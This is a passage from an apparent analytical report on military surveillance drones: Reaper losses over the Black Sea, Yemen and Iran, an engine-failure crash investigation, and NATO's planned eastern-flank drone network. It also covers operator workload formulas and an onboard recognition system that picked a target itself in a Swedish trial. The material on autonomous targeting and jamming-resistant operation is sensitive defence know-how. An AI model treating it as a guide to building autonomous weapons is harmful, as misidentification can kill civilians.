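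Japan's power to direct the collection is also unclear. Carriere writes that the American team leader "coordinated intelligence collection efforts" among the three nationalities, so the cell does more than analyze the images it receives. Coordination could mean proposing places to look, or making sure that two teams do not watch the same ship. Neither would give Japan operational control of an American drone. As host, Japan could object to a deployment at one of its bases, but that would be a poor way to influence where a drone points its camera on a given day.

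Japan needs its own aircraft for surveillance under its own command. Its air force received three Global Hawks in 2022 and 2023 and based them at Misawa, in northern Japan. In 2024 its navy chose the SeaGuardian, a maritime drone related to the Reaper. Japan can decide where to send these drones, but American companies make both types, so it probably has some of the same dependence on American software support that Australia has accepted.

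### Orders today, software next year

If a foreign survey ship turned towards an undersea cable at night, the crew of an Australian Triton watching it could follow it for as long as fuel and Australian orders allowed. Japanese analysts at Yokota, watching through an American Reaper, might recognise the danger just as quickly, but they would have to ask the Americans to keep the camera on the ship. An American commander who needed the Reaper elsewhere could send it away, and the analysts would lose their view within minutes.

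Australia depends on the US Navy for Triton upgrades, but if the Navy cancelled one, the aircraft could still fly with the software already installed. The effects would build up over months or years as faults went uncorrected, spares ran short or the aircraft failed to keep up with new radars and radios. Losing access to shared data could cause problems sooner. The audit office's sheet lists access to foreign databases and systems as a condition of full delivery, because Australia needs them to distribute some of its intelligence during or after a flight.

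Legislators also get different evidence from the two arrangements. Australia bought aircraft, so its auditors can trace a payment for sense-and-avoid equipment and establish that it has not arrived. A joint analysis cell may have a budget for desks, staff and computers, but an audit of that budget would reveal little about which feeds the Americans withheld or which Japanese requests they refused. Members of Japan's parliament can question ministers about the Japanese analysts at Yokota, but the American crews take their orders from a chain of command that answers to Washington.

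## Drones attacked or lost over the Black Sea, Yemen and Iran

Allied governments can stop a surveillance flight by refusing it a runway, a route or a task, and opponents can stop one by attacking the drone. On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American Reaper over the Black Sea and one of them struck its propeller, according to U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023). The crew had to bring the drone down in the sea. Russia denies that its jet touched the drone.

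### Nineteen passes

The unarmed Reaper had taken off from Romania and was flying at 25,000 feet southwest of Crimea. A US Air Force official told ABC News that the jets made 19 close passes over at least half an hour and sprayed fuel on the drone during the last three or four. On the final pass, a Su-27 approached fast from behind, pulled up and hit the propeller at the drone's tail.

The crew had a poor view of the encounter. U.S. European Command's *Camera footage release from U.S. Air Force MQ-9 interaction with Russian SU-27* (2023) describes two of the jet's passes, filmed by a camera under the drone. In the first, the picture breaks up as the jet flies overhead, probably because the jet or its fuel came between the drone's antenna and the satellite. The propeller is still intact afterwards. In the second, the jet comes closer and the picture disappears for about 60 seconds. When it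 returns, one propeller blade is damaged. *US military releases video from Russian fighter jet crash with drone* (Martinez, 2023) reports that communications with the drone were down for that minute. The crew therefore probably could not steer it either.

The crew had few options even with a working link. A Reaper's top speed is about 300 mph, while a fighter's is 1,200 to 1,900 mph, according to *U.S. military has lost 2 more MQ-9 Reaper drones*, a CBS News report carried by WDEF. The crew could turn or descend, but they would see the result late because of the satellite delay.

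Task & Purpose reported that the collision made the drone uncontrollable and the US military decided to crash it, while ABC News reported that controllers glided it into the sea. Both versions may be right if the crew had lost the propeller's thrust but could still steer. The Air Force's map supports a glide, because it puts the collision 50 to 60 nautical miles from land and the crash 75 to 85 miles out. The operators erased sensitive software during the descent, according to a White House spokesman quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023). American officials believed that Russia later recovered only small pieces of the wreck.

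FLYING's *Russian Fighter Downs USAF MQ-9 Reaper Over Black Sea* reports that the Russian defence ministry said its fighters used no weapons and "did not come into contact" with the drone. The ministry blamed the crash on the drone's sharp manoeuvring. It also said the Reaper's transponder was off, while the American official said it was on. The footage badly weakens the claim of no contact, since it shows the propeller intact and then damaged after a single very close pass. It doesn't show whether the transponder was on.

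According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US drone-Russian jet collision swirls in debate. What happened?*, Russia also complained that the drone had entered an area that Russia had declared off-limits. A state can warn aircraft away from a zone over international waters, but it cannot legally close that airspace.

Nobody outside Russia knows whether the pilot meant to hit the drone. Michigan Public (2023) reported that American officials believed senior Russians had approved the harassment, but officials quoted by The War Zone saw no clear evidence of whether the Russians intended to bring the drone down. The commander of US air forces in Europe said the collision nearly caused both aircraft to crash, which makes a deliberate ramming less likely. Russia's defence minister gave the pilots state awards three days after the collision, so he at least approved of the result.

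The United States soon sent another Reaper to roughly the same area to survey the crash site and watch the Russians search for debris (CNN, 2023). Although Russia had not fired a shot, the United States then moved its flights farther south, away from Crimea. An official said the purpose was "to avoid being too provocative" (Liebermann and Sciutto, 2023, *US flying surveillance drones farther south over Black Sea*). A senior officer said that the sensors collected poorer intelligence from farther away, and that satellites could make up only part of the difference because they spend less time over a target (Sciutto, 2023, *New US drone routes over the Black Sea 'definitely limit' intelligence gathering*).

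### Empty aircraft and crewed ones

Six months earlier, on 29 September 2022, a Russian Su-27 had released a missile near a British Rivet Joint over the Black Sea. The Rivet Joint is a crewed aircraft that collects radio and radar signals. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, told the Commons that Russia blamed a technical malfunction and that Britain's own analysis supported this explanation. A year later the BBC, citing Western defence sources, reported instead that the pilot had misunderstood an instruction and thought he had permission to fire. According to the BBC, his first missile missed and a second fell from the wing. Britain suspended the patrols after the incident, then resumed them with fighter escorts.

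On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4, a Global Hawk variant and forerunner of the Triton, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace. The US military said it was about 34 kilometres from the Iranian coast, outside the 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) of territorial waters. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran and then cancelled them, writing that they were "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone". An Iranian general said his forces had chosen not to shoot down a nearby American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard.

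Iran's shootdown of an American drone in 2019 is the best evidence that attacking an uncrewed aircraft is an easier decision and less likely to provoke retaliation, because leaders on both sides said they acted as they did partly because no crew was aboard. They may have had other reasons. Trump had campaigned against new wars in the Middle East, and Iran had a strong incentive to present itself as restrained. The United States still responded with sanctions and, according to American press reports, a cyberattack.

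The two Black Sea cases are weaker evidence. If the BBC's account is correct, a Russian pilot tried to shoot down an aircraft with a full crew aboard, and Britain did not retaliate either. Britain instead gave its crewed aircraft an escort, while the United States moved its drones away. Once open war began in 2026, Iran shot down crewed American fighters as well as drones. Having no crew seems to matter most in a crisis short of war, when an attacker wants to send a message without killing anyone. The owner may also benefit, because losing a drone does not force it to respond with bombing.

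When a drone is shot down, there is no crew to rescue. After Iran shot down two F-15s in early April 2026, Trump said that one rescue had involved 68 fighters, 48 tankers, 13 rescue aircraft and four bombers. The United States lost two special operations transports during the operation, each worth more than $100 million. In Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet*, Houston Cantwell, a retired general who oversaw drone pilots at Creech, said he would much rather lose "robot planes" than mount such a mission. Commanders who think this way will send drones where they would not send crews, and will lose more drones.

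### How many Reapers

Losses mounted first over Yemen, where the Houthis, an Iran-backed armed movement, have been shooting at Reapers since 2017. Baldor (2025) reported that they shot down seven in less than six weeks in the spring of 2025, including three in the final week. The seven drones were worth more than $200 million in total.

The United States lost far more drones in the war that it and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon has published no full list, so the public figures come mostly from unnamed officials. CBS News kept a running count, which WDEF carried early in the war and Antiwar.com later repeated in *US Lost 24 MQ-9 Reaper Drones in Iran War*. The Washington Times (2026) used figures from the Congressional Research Service, which prepares reports for American legislators. The Jerusalem Post gave a defence official's estimate from July. The highest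 figure comes from the Washington Post's report of 13 August, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Reapers lost | What the figure covers | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the war | 11 | Iran war | WDEF |
| April | At least 35 | 16 over Iran, 7 over Yemen in spring 2025, 12 accidents since 2021 | Task & Purpose |
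| Late April or after | About 24 | Iran war, including 8 in April | *US Lost 24 MQ-9 Reaper Drones in Iran War* |
| June | 28 | Iran war | The Washington Times |
| June | At least 45 | Middle East since 2017, including 17 that the Houthis shot down | The Washington Times |
| July | About 30 | Reapers that Iran shot down | The Jerusalem Post |
| August | At least 45 | Iran war, all causes | The Philadelphia Inquirer |

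The figure of 45 lost drones has been used for two different totals. In June it covered nine years in the Middle East, with 28 lost in the Iran war and 17 over Yemen. In August the Washington Post's three officials gave it as the total for the Iran war alone. Someone may have confused the two, though the Post describes its figure as losses "during the war with Iran" and compares it with the pre-war fleet. The Jerusalem Post and TechRadar's *$1.3 billion lost as 45 US MQ-9 Reaper drones were decimated* repeat the Washington Post's number, so they do not confirm it independently.

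The reported losses can be roughly checked against the size of the fleet. According to the Post, the Air Force had about 165 Reapers before the war, and the Marine Corps had 20 and has lost none of them. In May Lieutenant General David Tabor told the Senate that about 135 remained. If he meant only the Air Force's fleet, it had lost about 30 by then, close to the Congressional Research Service's count of 28. Reaching 45 by mid-August would take another 15 losses in three months, or a different way of counting. That many losses are possible, since the drones were in heavy use around the Strait of Hormuz, but the increase is large enough to treat the figure of 45 as unconfirmed. The Pentagon declined to comment on that figure.

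Estimates of the cost vary more than the counts. The Post's total of over $1.3 billion is based on a price of at least $30 million per aircraft. The manufacturer confirmed to Task & Purpose an earlier price of about $16 million, which would put the cost of 45 Reapers at about $720 million. The higher price is probably closer to the replacement cost, because the newer MQ-9B sells for about $30 million.

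### Shot down, cut off or broken

Enemy fire accounts for most of the losses over Yemen and Iran. Reapers are slow and often fly low, and WDEF notes that they were designed for counter-terrorism missions against opponents with few air defences. Officials told ABC News, in a report carried by KVNU, that incoming Iranian fire had also destroyed some Reapers on the ground.

A fourth official told the Washington Post that an unspecified number of drones had crashed after the communications link to their operators failed, but gave no cause for the failures. Operators at a control station may be unable to tell a faulty satellite terminal from deliberate jamming. If the links were jammed, the enemy caused these losses too. The Post also did not explain why the drones failed to return on their stored routes.

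Accidents far from any enemy have continued. Task & Purpose counted 12 since 2021 in Air Force reports, some due to mechanical failure and others to pilots' mistakes. In November 2023 a Reaper in Africa had a propulsion failure after take-off, according to the U.S. Air Force. In December 2024 another lost its propeller in flight and fell into the Mediterranean. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2025) put the loss at $13.1 million.

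Accidents are much easier to study than combat losses. The Air Force publishes a report on each serious accident, usually a year or more afterwards, covering timings, maintenance records and crew training. These reports can be detailed enough to identify which wire failed in a Reaper. The Air Force has released nothing comparable on the combat losses over Iran, so outsiders can't tell how many of those Reapers lost their link.

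Even less is public about the US Navy Triton that sent the lost-link code over the Persian Gulf in April 2026. The Aviationist reported that it disappeared from flight trackers, but it could have crashed, landed or stopped broadcasting its position. The Washington Times's list of war losses totals at least 42 aircraft, but the types it names account for only 40. The other two could include a Triton, or they could be the two transports from the April rescue.

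### Ten minutes without an engine

The U.S. Air Force's report on a crash on 31 August 2025 describes in detail how a remote crew handled an emergency. A pilot and sensor operator at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota were flying an armed Reaper back to its base in the Middle East after a 19-hour mission. The regular pilot had just left for a toilet break, and the shift's operations supervisor had taken over the controls. At 14:03:43 UTC the engine began to lose power.

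The aircraft's software reacted first. It switched the engine controller to a backup mode and tried to restart the engine within seconds, then tried again almost six minutes later. The crew worked through their engine failure checklist and attempted a manual restart about a minute after the second automatic one. That failed too, as did another manual attempt that the checklist did not require.

Meanwhile, the regular pilot returned and acted as a safety observer. Another observer helped with communications and checked that the crew followed the checklists, and a fellow pilot helped talk to air traffic control. A liaison officer told the crew to try for a soft landing that would preserve the aircraft. The crew looked for flat desert away from populated areas and changed their choice of site several times.

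The crew lost the link to the Reaper below 2,000 feet. They disabled the command link, as procedure required, and the drone came down near the spot they had chosen. The impact collapsed its landing gear. American forces removed sensitive equipment and destroyed the rest on site. White (2026) calculates in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* that the crew had flown the drone without power for nearly ten minutes.

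The investigators concluded that a wire inside the fuel control unit had rubbed against its casing until it failed, and that stray voltage had then closed a fuel valve. Without fuel, neither the software nor the pilot could restart the engine. Nobody recovered the failed part, so the investigators relied on the aircraft's data logs, on known cases of the same wire chafing, and on a test in which the manufacturer suddenly closed the valve and reproduced the recorded fuel readings.

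Ground staff had installed the engine three days before, and this was its first flight. According to the report, most types of aircraft need a check flight after an engine replacement, but the Reaper does not. Nobody made one, and nobody told the crew the engine was new. The investigators' list of relevant human factors included inadequate guidance, inadequate planning or briefing, and an automated system that created a hazardous condition. They named only the wire as the cause.

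A check flight might not have prevented the crash, because the engine ran normally for 18 hours and 40 minutes before it failed, far longer than a typical test flight. Removing the top cover of the fuel control unit would have been more useful, but the engine company's standard inspection does not include that step. A stronger reason for a check flight is that the crew can stay near the runway, where they have a better chance of gliding the drone back if a new engine fails early. This matters even with nobody aboard, because an armed drone that crashes in another country is a hazard.

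Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Abbreviated Accident Investigation Report Released* (2026) announced the findings almost a year after the crash and did not name the country where it happened. Legislators there would not be able to tell from the report whether the American drone had crashed on their territory or elsewhere in a region covering the whole Middle East.

### Would more autonomy have saved them?

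The losses suggest an argument for more autonomy, because a drone that could detect a threat, turn away from it and land without a radio link would not depend on a pilot thousands of miles away who sees events after a delay. How much this would help depends on what destroyed each aircraft.

A missile flying at 1,000 metres a second covers 500 metres during the half-second satellite delay, before anyone has made a decision. Software on board could release a decoy at once, but this needs only a fixed rule and a sensor to detect the missile, which is automation in the strict sense. The drone must also carry decoys. The manufacturer sells pods for the Reaper, and Cantwell described options that include flares, strips of metal that confuse radar, and jammers. He said that until the Iran war nobody had thought them worth the money. Without such equipment, a drone with better software would still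 be slow and have little chance of outrunning a missile.

Autonomy would have made little difference over the Black Sea. Software might have turned the Reaper away from the jets sooner, but they were several times faster and could have followed. An unexpected turn with a fighter metres away could also have caused the collision. During the minute without contact, the drone mainly needed to stay level and keep trying to restore it, which ordinary lost-link programming can handle.

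Autonomy could help most with the link failures over Iran. An aircraft that can find a runway and land by itself needs no crew in radio range at the end of its stored route. If it can also estimate its remaining fuel and choose a closer airfield, it might survive when the planned route no longer works. But nobody has published how many Reapers crashed after their links failed, or whether they ran out of fuel, lost their navigation signals or flew into air defences while following old instructions. A second satellite link or a receiver that resists jamming might have saved just as many, and would have kept people in control of the cameras and weapons.

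The drone that crashed in August 2025 already had some of the relevant automation. It tried to restart automatically twice, but both attempts failed for the same reason as the crew's. Software that chose a landing site might have helped after the crew lost the link, when the drone was below 2,000 feet. Before that, the crew had time to weigh damage to the aircraft against danger to people on the ground, and did so with advice from a liaison officer.

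One alternative is to fly drones farther from the threat. This protects them well, as the new routes over the Black Sea presumably did, but it suits a long-range radar better than a camera that must identify a small boat. Another is to send fighter escorts, which is expensive and puts crews back at risk. Cantwell estimated that fighters cost $5,000 to $40,000 an hour to fly, so two of them escorting a Reaper for 20 hours would cost $200,000 to $1.6 million, not counting the tankers. Britain could justify that for a Rivet Joint with people aboard. For an uncrewed aircraft worth $16 million to $30 million, it would be reasonable only on a few very dangerous or important flights.

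### What the Air Force wants next

The Air Force cannot simply order more MQ-9As. It ended production in 2020, and as of June 2026 the Pentagon and Congress had no funded plan to replace the losses, according to The Washington Times. Tabor told senators that the service was looking for ways to replenish the fleet quickly. The MQ-9B is available and has better equipment for bad weather and for avoiding other aircraft, but these improvements do little against missiles. In April, the manufacturer said that no American military service had announced a production contract for the MQ-9B.

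The Washington Post reports that, in the longer term, the Pentagon wants less expensive armed surveillance drones that can "swarm their targets". The Czech web portal volny.centrum.cz calls the programme Massed Modular Aircraft and says the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has run it since July 2026. The portal gives a range of about 1,500 kilometres, an endurance of around 20 hours and a design life of about 100 missions. These details need confirmation from the Air Force. The portal also states that 45 Reapers had been lost by the time of a ceasefire on 9 April, which is hard to reconcile with the much lower counts American reporters published that month.

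If the figures are right, each aircraft would fly about 2,000 hours (100 missions of 20 hours) before wearing out. The Reaper that crashed in August 2025 had flown more than 9,600 hours. To match a Reaper's purchase price per flying hour in peacetime, the new drone would have to cost roughly a fifth as much, or about $6 million against $30 million. But in a war like the one with Iran, a long design life is of little use if the enemy shoots the aircraft down on its tenth mission.

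If the Air Force replaced one Reaper with five cheap drones and kept a crew of three for each, every shift would need 15 people instead of three, and the money saved on aircraft would be spent on crews. A swarm is affordable only if one crew can supervise several drones. The Air Force would therefore need the extra autonomy mainly to reduce the number of crew, even if it did not help individual drones survive.

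## One operator, many drones on NATO's eastern flank

NATO's land forces are also counting on crews that can supervise many drones at once. Their Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative (EFDI) would place thousands of linked drones and sensors along the alliance's borders with Russia and Belarus, which TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* puts at 3,500 kilometres. Most of this system does not exist yet, but the plan is for software to fly the drones and search for intruders while people decide what to strike.

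### Three layers and a data network

US Army Europe and Africa developed the concept with NATO's Allied Land Command. Lieutenant Colonel Sam Rosenberg, who led the work, explains the reasoning in *Interview with Sam Rosenberg* (Manea, 2026). He expects Russia to rebuild its army within about two years of a ceasefire in Ukraine. Russia could then mass troops on the border faster than NATO could reinforce, seize some territory and use nuclear threats to keep it. The planners want machines to slow and thin out such an attack before soldiers have to fight it.

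They envisage a border zone with three layers and almost no people in it. In the first layer, drones and ground sensors detect and track Russian forces. In the second, cheap attack drones disrupt them, and in the third, long-range weapons destroy what is left. Surveillance drones belong mainly to the first layer, but their reports would direct the weapons in the other two.

A shared data system, the "data backbone", is supposed to connect the layers and the national networks behind them. Engineers who worked on it told Stars and Stripes (2026) that current data sharing resembles a telephone switchboard, with a separate connection for each pair of systems. Linking 100 systems that way takes 4,950 connections (100 × 99 ÷ 2), compared with 100 if they all use one common network. Rosenberg says each country will keep its data in its own cloud while passing warnings and targets to its neighbours.

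The rules for sharing lag behind the software. In *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (Wentling, 2026), a NATO official said the 32 allies currently share commercial data through exceptions and workarounds.

### Fielded, tested and planned

In July 2025, Defense News (2025) reported the first announcement of the project, which was then called the "Eastern Flank Deterrence Line" and was to start with the Baltic states. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, now describes it as a set of capabilities rather than a line, a unit or a plan, and says the allies must still develop and field 50 of them.

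Little of the initiative is in service. American Merops interceptors, small drones that attack other drones, had reached Poland and Romania before the Iran war began. The data network has been running since June 2026, but only for tests and exercises. Poland and the Baltic states are building bunkers and obstacles and installing sensors under national programmes, which the initiative is meant to complement.

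The allies have tested more than they have fielded:

- **Lithuania, September 2025:** German troops used ground robots and anti-drone equipment in their operations.
- **Finland, December 2025:** The trial concentrated on connecting systems.
- **Latvia, May 2026:** A Latvian brigade used ground robots in the exercise Crystal Arrow.
- **Germany, June 2026:** At the US Army's headquarters in Wiesbaden, engineers took in Lithuanian radar data and sent it to systems of the kind that Finnish platoon leaders use.
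- **Latvia, October 2026:** Latvia hosted trials of whether equipment from different suppliers could detect and respond to drones together.
- **Romania, 2026:** Five specialists connected three types of sensor to the Romanian air control centre in about four days.

*NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around ‘autonomous zone’* (Ruitenberg, 2026) describes the first three trials. *NATO Sets 2027 Goal for Eastern Flank Drone Defense* (Teige, 2026) reports the October trial. *Το ΝΑΤΟ χτίζει αντι-drone τείχος από τη Φινλανδία μέχρι τη Μαύρη Θάλασσα*, myportal.gr's Greek summary of a Defense News article, covers the Romanian test. These trials mostly concerned connections between systems, and none of the accounts gives the number of drones that one person supervised.

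NATO next aims for an initial counter-drone capability in 2027, Adamowski (2026) reports in *NATO to launch counter-drone eastern flank deterrence initiative next year*. Eight countries from Finland to Bulgaria are due to take part first. This initial capability is much less than the full concept, because a network of radars and microphones can warn of an incoming drone without any surveillance drones. NATO also planned a test by the end of 2026 in which one country's sensor would pass targeting data to another country's weapon, Rozouvan reports in *NATO plans first cross border sensor-to-shooter test*.

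The initiative also has competition. *Buzzkill*, a European Council on Foreign Relations policy paper on drone defence, calls the NATO, EU and national projects on the eastern flank a "hotch-potch" that could duplicate work and delay a common picture of the airspace. It describes the national projects as the most promising.

### How many drones one person can supervise

Major Ben Schiff, the American product manager for the data backbone, gave this reason for automating the flying: "We can't fly a million drones at the same time." He wants software to take over the most boring parts of a flight, when a drone circles in search of something, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile Pro TV's summary of a Politico report.

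The arithmetic supports him even for far fewer drones. Keeping 1,000 drones in the air with a Reaper's crew of three and eight-hour shifts would take 9,000 people a day, not counting cover for leave and training. One operator per drone would still mean 3,000 people. NATO's whole Phoenix force had about 20 trained pilots in 2022.

The number of drones that one operator can supervise effectively is the fan-out (FO). It depends on two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone can manage alone before its work suffers, and interaction time (IT) is how long it then needs its operator. While the first drone is managing alone, the operator can attend to NT ÷ IT others. Adding the first drone back gives:

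FO = NT/IT + 1

If a drone can operate unattended for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the operator's attention, one operator can supervise 10 drones (9 ÷ 1 + 1).

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003) reaches the same result from the share of the operator's time that one robot uses. In this example, each drone takes 1 minute in every 10, so ten drones take all of the operator's time. The paper uses interaction "effort" instead of time, because an operator may still be thinking about a robot after letting go of the controls. Effort is more realistic, but harder to measure than time.

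The formula assumes that the operator switches instantly and that no two drones need help at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added waiting time (WT). A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because he needs time to work out what it is doing, or because he has not noticed that it needs him. With all the waiting in one term, the formula becomes:

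FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Adding two minutes of waiting to each interaction reduces the fan-out in the example to 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1, or 4 drones. The reduction is large because each interaction takes three minutes instead of one.

Whether four drones is the limit depends on the cause of the wait. If the operator spends the two-minute wait studying the drone's situation, each drone occupies him for 3 minutes in every 12, and four drones fill his time. If the drone is only queuing while he deals with another, four drones occupy him for 4 minutes in every 12. He would then have time for more drones, but each extra one would lengthen the queue.

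Even at a fan-out of 10 drones per operator, Schiff's hypothetical force of a million drones would need 100,000 operators on duty at once. If one person supervised 1,000 drones that each needed a minute of attention in turn, every drone would have to operate unattended for 999 minutes, or almost 17 hours, between turns.

### What happened when people tried

Simulator studies consistently show that automation lets one person handle more aircraft, but that the gain stops sooner than the simple formula predicts. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones while completing a route, searching for targets and watching for system faults. Spoken and other audible alerts helped with the faults and the route. An autopilot, which freed the pilots from steering, also helped them find more targets. This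 is the best support for Schiff's division of work, although the study didn't test more than two drones.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested larger numbers in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, performance and awareness of the situation fell significantly. The researchers suggested that performance suffers badly once an operator is busy more than 70 per cent of the time. With that limit, the operator in the example above could supervise seven drones instead of ten, even without any waiting.

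A missile flies itself to a target and doesn't send back hours of video, so these figures are probably too high for surveillance drones. Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulation was closer to surveillance work. When they included the time drones spent waiting for the operator, their estimates of how many drones one operator could handle fell by up to 67 per cent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. The estimate fell by 36 per cent even when the drones were highly automated and the operator only stepped in for exceptions.

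A much larger field trial seems to contradict these limits. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied exercises run by the American research agency DARPA, in which one commander directed a swarm of more than 100 air and ground vehicles. His estimated workload often passed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and he completed the missions. The fan-out formula hardly applies here, because he gave ready-made tactics to groups of vehicles instead of attending to each one in turn. He was also an expert and had the swarm's developers nearby, advantages that a conscript on a night shift in Latvia would not have.

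### Alarms all at once

Unlike software that flies a drone, software that searches for intruders creates work for the operator even when it works well, because someone has to check every possible vehicle it reports. If each drone raised one false alarm every ten minutes and each alarm took a minute to check, a hundred drones would produce 600 false alarms an hour, enough to occupy ten operators full-time even with no Russian intruders. Stricter recognition software would reduce that number, which a better autopilot would not, but it would also miss more real vehicles.

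An invasion would also break the assumption that drones need help at different times. If ten drones report tanks at the same moment, an operator who takes a minute over each report reaches the last one after nine minutes. A column moving at 36 kilometres an hour would have travelled 5.4 kilometres by then. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance puts the time from detection to strike on the eastern flank at as little as three to five minutes. The operator could check only three to five of the ten reports in that time.

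Commanders could add operators at busy moments or let software rank the reports. Either would help, but ranking also determines which reports the operator never sees. An operator with a minute per report may come to approve whatever the software suggests. This risk is even greater for analysts at headquarters.

### The US Air Force's unfinished attempts

For about 20 years, the US Air Force has wanted one pilot to control several drones. In the 2000s it introduced a control station from which one pilot could fly up to four Predators, each with its own sensor operator. This reduced the number of pilots needed, but not the number of sensor operators. It worked best during quiet periods, such as when all four aircraft were in transit, because an aircraft that found something could immediately need the pilot's full attention. The arrangement never became standard practice.

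Later plans depended on more capable software. In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the service expected drones to fly autonomously and attack targets automatically between 2015 and 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014) reported that squadrons of pilots and sensor operators might no longer be needed in five or ten years. Presenting a later plan for small drones, Colonel Brandon Baker told the magazine that flying Predators and Reapers by hand "can't happen in the future". He wanted one pilot "on the loop", in charge of a fleet of small aircraft that would largely fly themselves, while people still decided on air strikes.

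In August 2025, a pilot and a sensor operator in South Dakota were still flying a single Reaper when its engine failed, and at least three other people helped them through the ten-minute emergency. The Air Force's experience doesn't show that the eastern flank plan will fail, because a small drone that costs a few thousand dollars doesn't need five people to save it. But officers also presented the old forecasts with confidence, and those were wrong about the timing.

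### Recognition when the radio is jammed

Russia would almost certainly jam the links between drones and their operators. Rosenberg lists resistance to electronic warfare among the remaining gaps. One response is to put recognition software on the drone, so the drone can keep searching without sending video. The software, trained on many pictures, matches camera images to the types of object it has learned and records a label, a position and a degree of confidence.

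This also helps when the link is weak but still working. A label and a position take up a few hundred bytes, while video might need 250,000 bytes every second, so the drone can send a report through interference that would block video. But the operator receives only the word "tank" and cannot check what the camera saw. If he orders a strike on that basis, he is making the decision solely on evidence supplied by the software.

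The Swedish company Scaleout Systems has been testing such software in DIANA, a NATO innovation programme. Its founders came from Uppsala University and originally developed AI for lorries. RBC-Ukraine, relaying a report by Ars Technica, describes a trial in Sweden in January 2026 with ALMA, a cheap attack drone that Scaleout is working on with the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors. The drone found, identified and located all the potential threats by itself. Following priorities people had set beforehand, it chose an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable target and aimed its explosives at it without a direct command from an operator.

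The test shows that a small onboard computer can do the searching, though "all the potential threats" is hard to assess without knowing the number of targets, the weather, or how hard the targets were to see. More importantly, people in the Swedish trial decided which kinds of target mattered most, but the drone chose the particular vehicle. WNOZ, a German newspaper, quotes Schiff in *Angst vor Moskau* as saying that people make all targeting decisions in the initiative. The trial was not part of the initiative, so it does not prove Schiff wrong, but it shows that NATO has supported technology that can leave the choice of a particular target to either a person or the drone.

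Brigadier Chris Gent of Allied Land Command, however, told Ruitenberg that allies differ on whether autonomous sensors may fire weapons, and Rosenberg lists "autonomy authorities" among the unsolved problems. The promise that a person will decide on every strike therefore looks more like what the system's builders currently intend than a rule all allies have accepted.

In a second Swedish test, in June, computers at field posts continued training the recognition software after losing contact with the central laboratory, and shared the updates once the connection returned. This could help a unit whose opponent changes camouflage. It also means the laboratory may never have tested the version in use on a given day. A state that approved the software before deployment would need to decide how much the software could change before it needed approval again.

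### Supervision without a link

An operator who cannot see or reach a drone isn't supervising it in any ordinary sense. He can't veto its actions, so he is out of the loop until the connection returns. Until then, people control the drone only through what they decided before take-off: the area it may search, how long it may stay, which objects it should report and what it must do if it gets no response. If the drone returns, they can read its log.

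It may be acceptable for an unarmed drone to follow earlier instructions while out of contact. If it misidentifies a tractor, it can do little harm until it reports to someone, who can then ask to see the image. The instructions can still go out of date, as happened with the Reaper lost in May 2017, which followed an old route away from its airfield. Near a border, the drone could also cross into another country. Jamming can disrupt satellite navigation too, and a surveillance drone that strays into Belarus might look like the start of an attack.

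A time limit would contain some of these risks. The drone could continue searching alone for perhaps 20 minutes, then turn back if it had not heard from an operator. The limit should depend on how quickly conditions on the ground are likely to change, not on how long the battery lasts. The same 20 minutes would be far harder to justify for an armed drone, because civilians could enter the area after a person last looked at it.

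### Across an ally's boundary

Control of the initiative's drones can move between sites. During tests, staff in Wiesbaden have at times steered drones over the Baltic region. Schiff told the German news agency dpa, whose report WNOZ published, that any working control centre with a connection could take over. This makes the network harder to disable, since destroying one centre would not stop the drones, but it also makes it harder to know who is responsible at a given moment.

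Suppose a Lithuanian drone is watching the border with Belarus when jamming cuts its link to its control centre. Staff in Wiesbaden take control of it and steer it north into Latvia's sector, where its software mistakes a farmer's lorry for a military vehicle. A Latvian unit fires on the lorry and hits it.

Lithuania owns the drone and keeps full command of it, but the staff in Wiesbaden steered it there, without choosing the target. Latvia decided to fire and has the clearest responsibility for that decision, though its officers relied on a label from another country's aircraft. If they had no time to ask for the picture, the people who set that pace share some of the blame.

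The division is clearer when the receiving state makes a new decision. Rosenberg describes one country detecting a threat and passing it to a second, which can then attack it. But Gent also spoke of sensors that could "trigger each other's effectors across international boundaries". If that means an automatic response, Latvia would have to consent before anyone knew which sensor would trigger it or what that sensor would report. National caveats would then have to be set in the software, because an officer with a red card could not react in a few seconds.

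The allies could hand over flight control as crews do. One centre would remain responsible until another confirmed that it had control, and the network would record the time of the handover. If a drone lost every link, the last state to have controlled it would be responsible for where it went, including any damage it caused by crashing in a neighbouring country. This rule would ensure that a state remained responsible for a drone while it was out of contact, but it would not settle who is responsible for a strike.

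The records could still be difficult to assemble. If each ally keeps its data in its own cloud, the drone's instructions might be stored in Lithuania, the steering commands in Wiesbaden and the order to fire in Latvia. A Latvian investigator could demand the record of the order to fire, but would have to ask two other governments for the rest.

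## Project Maven and the software that analyses drone imagery

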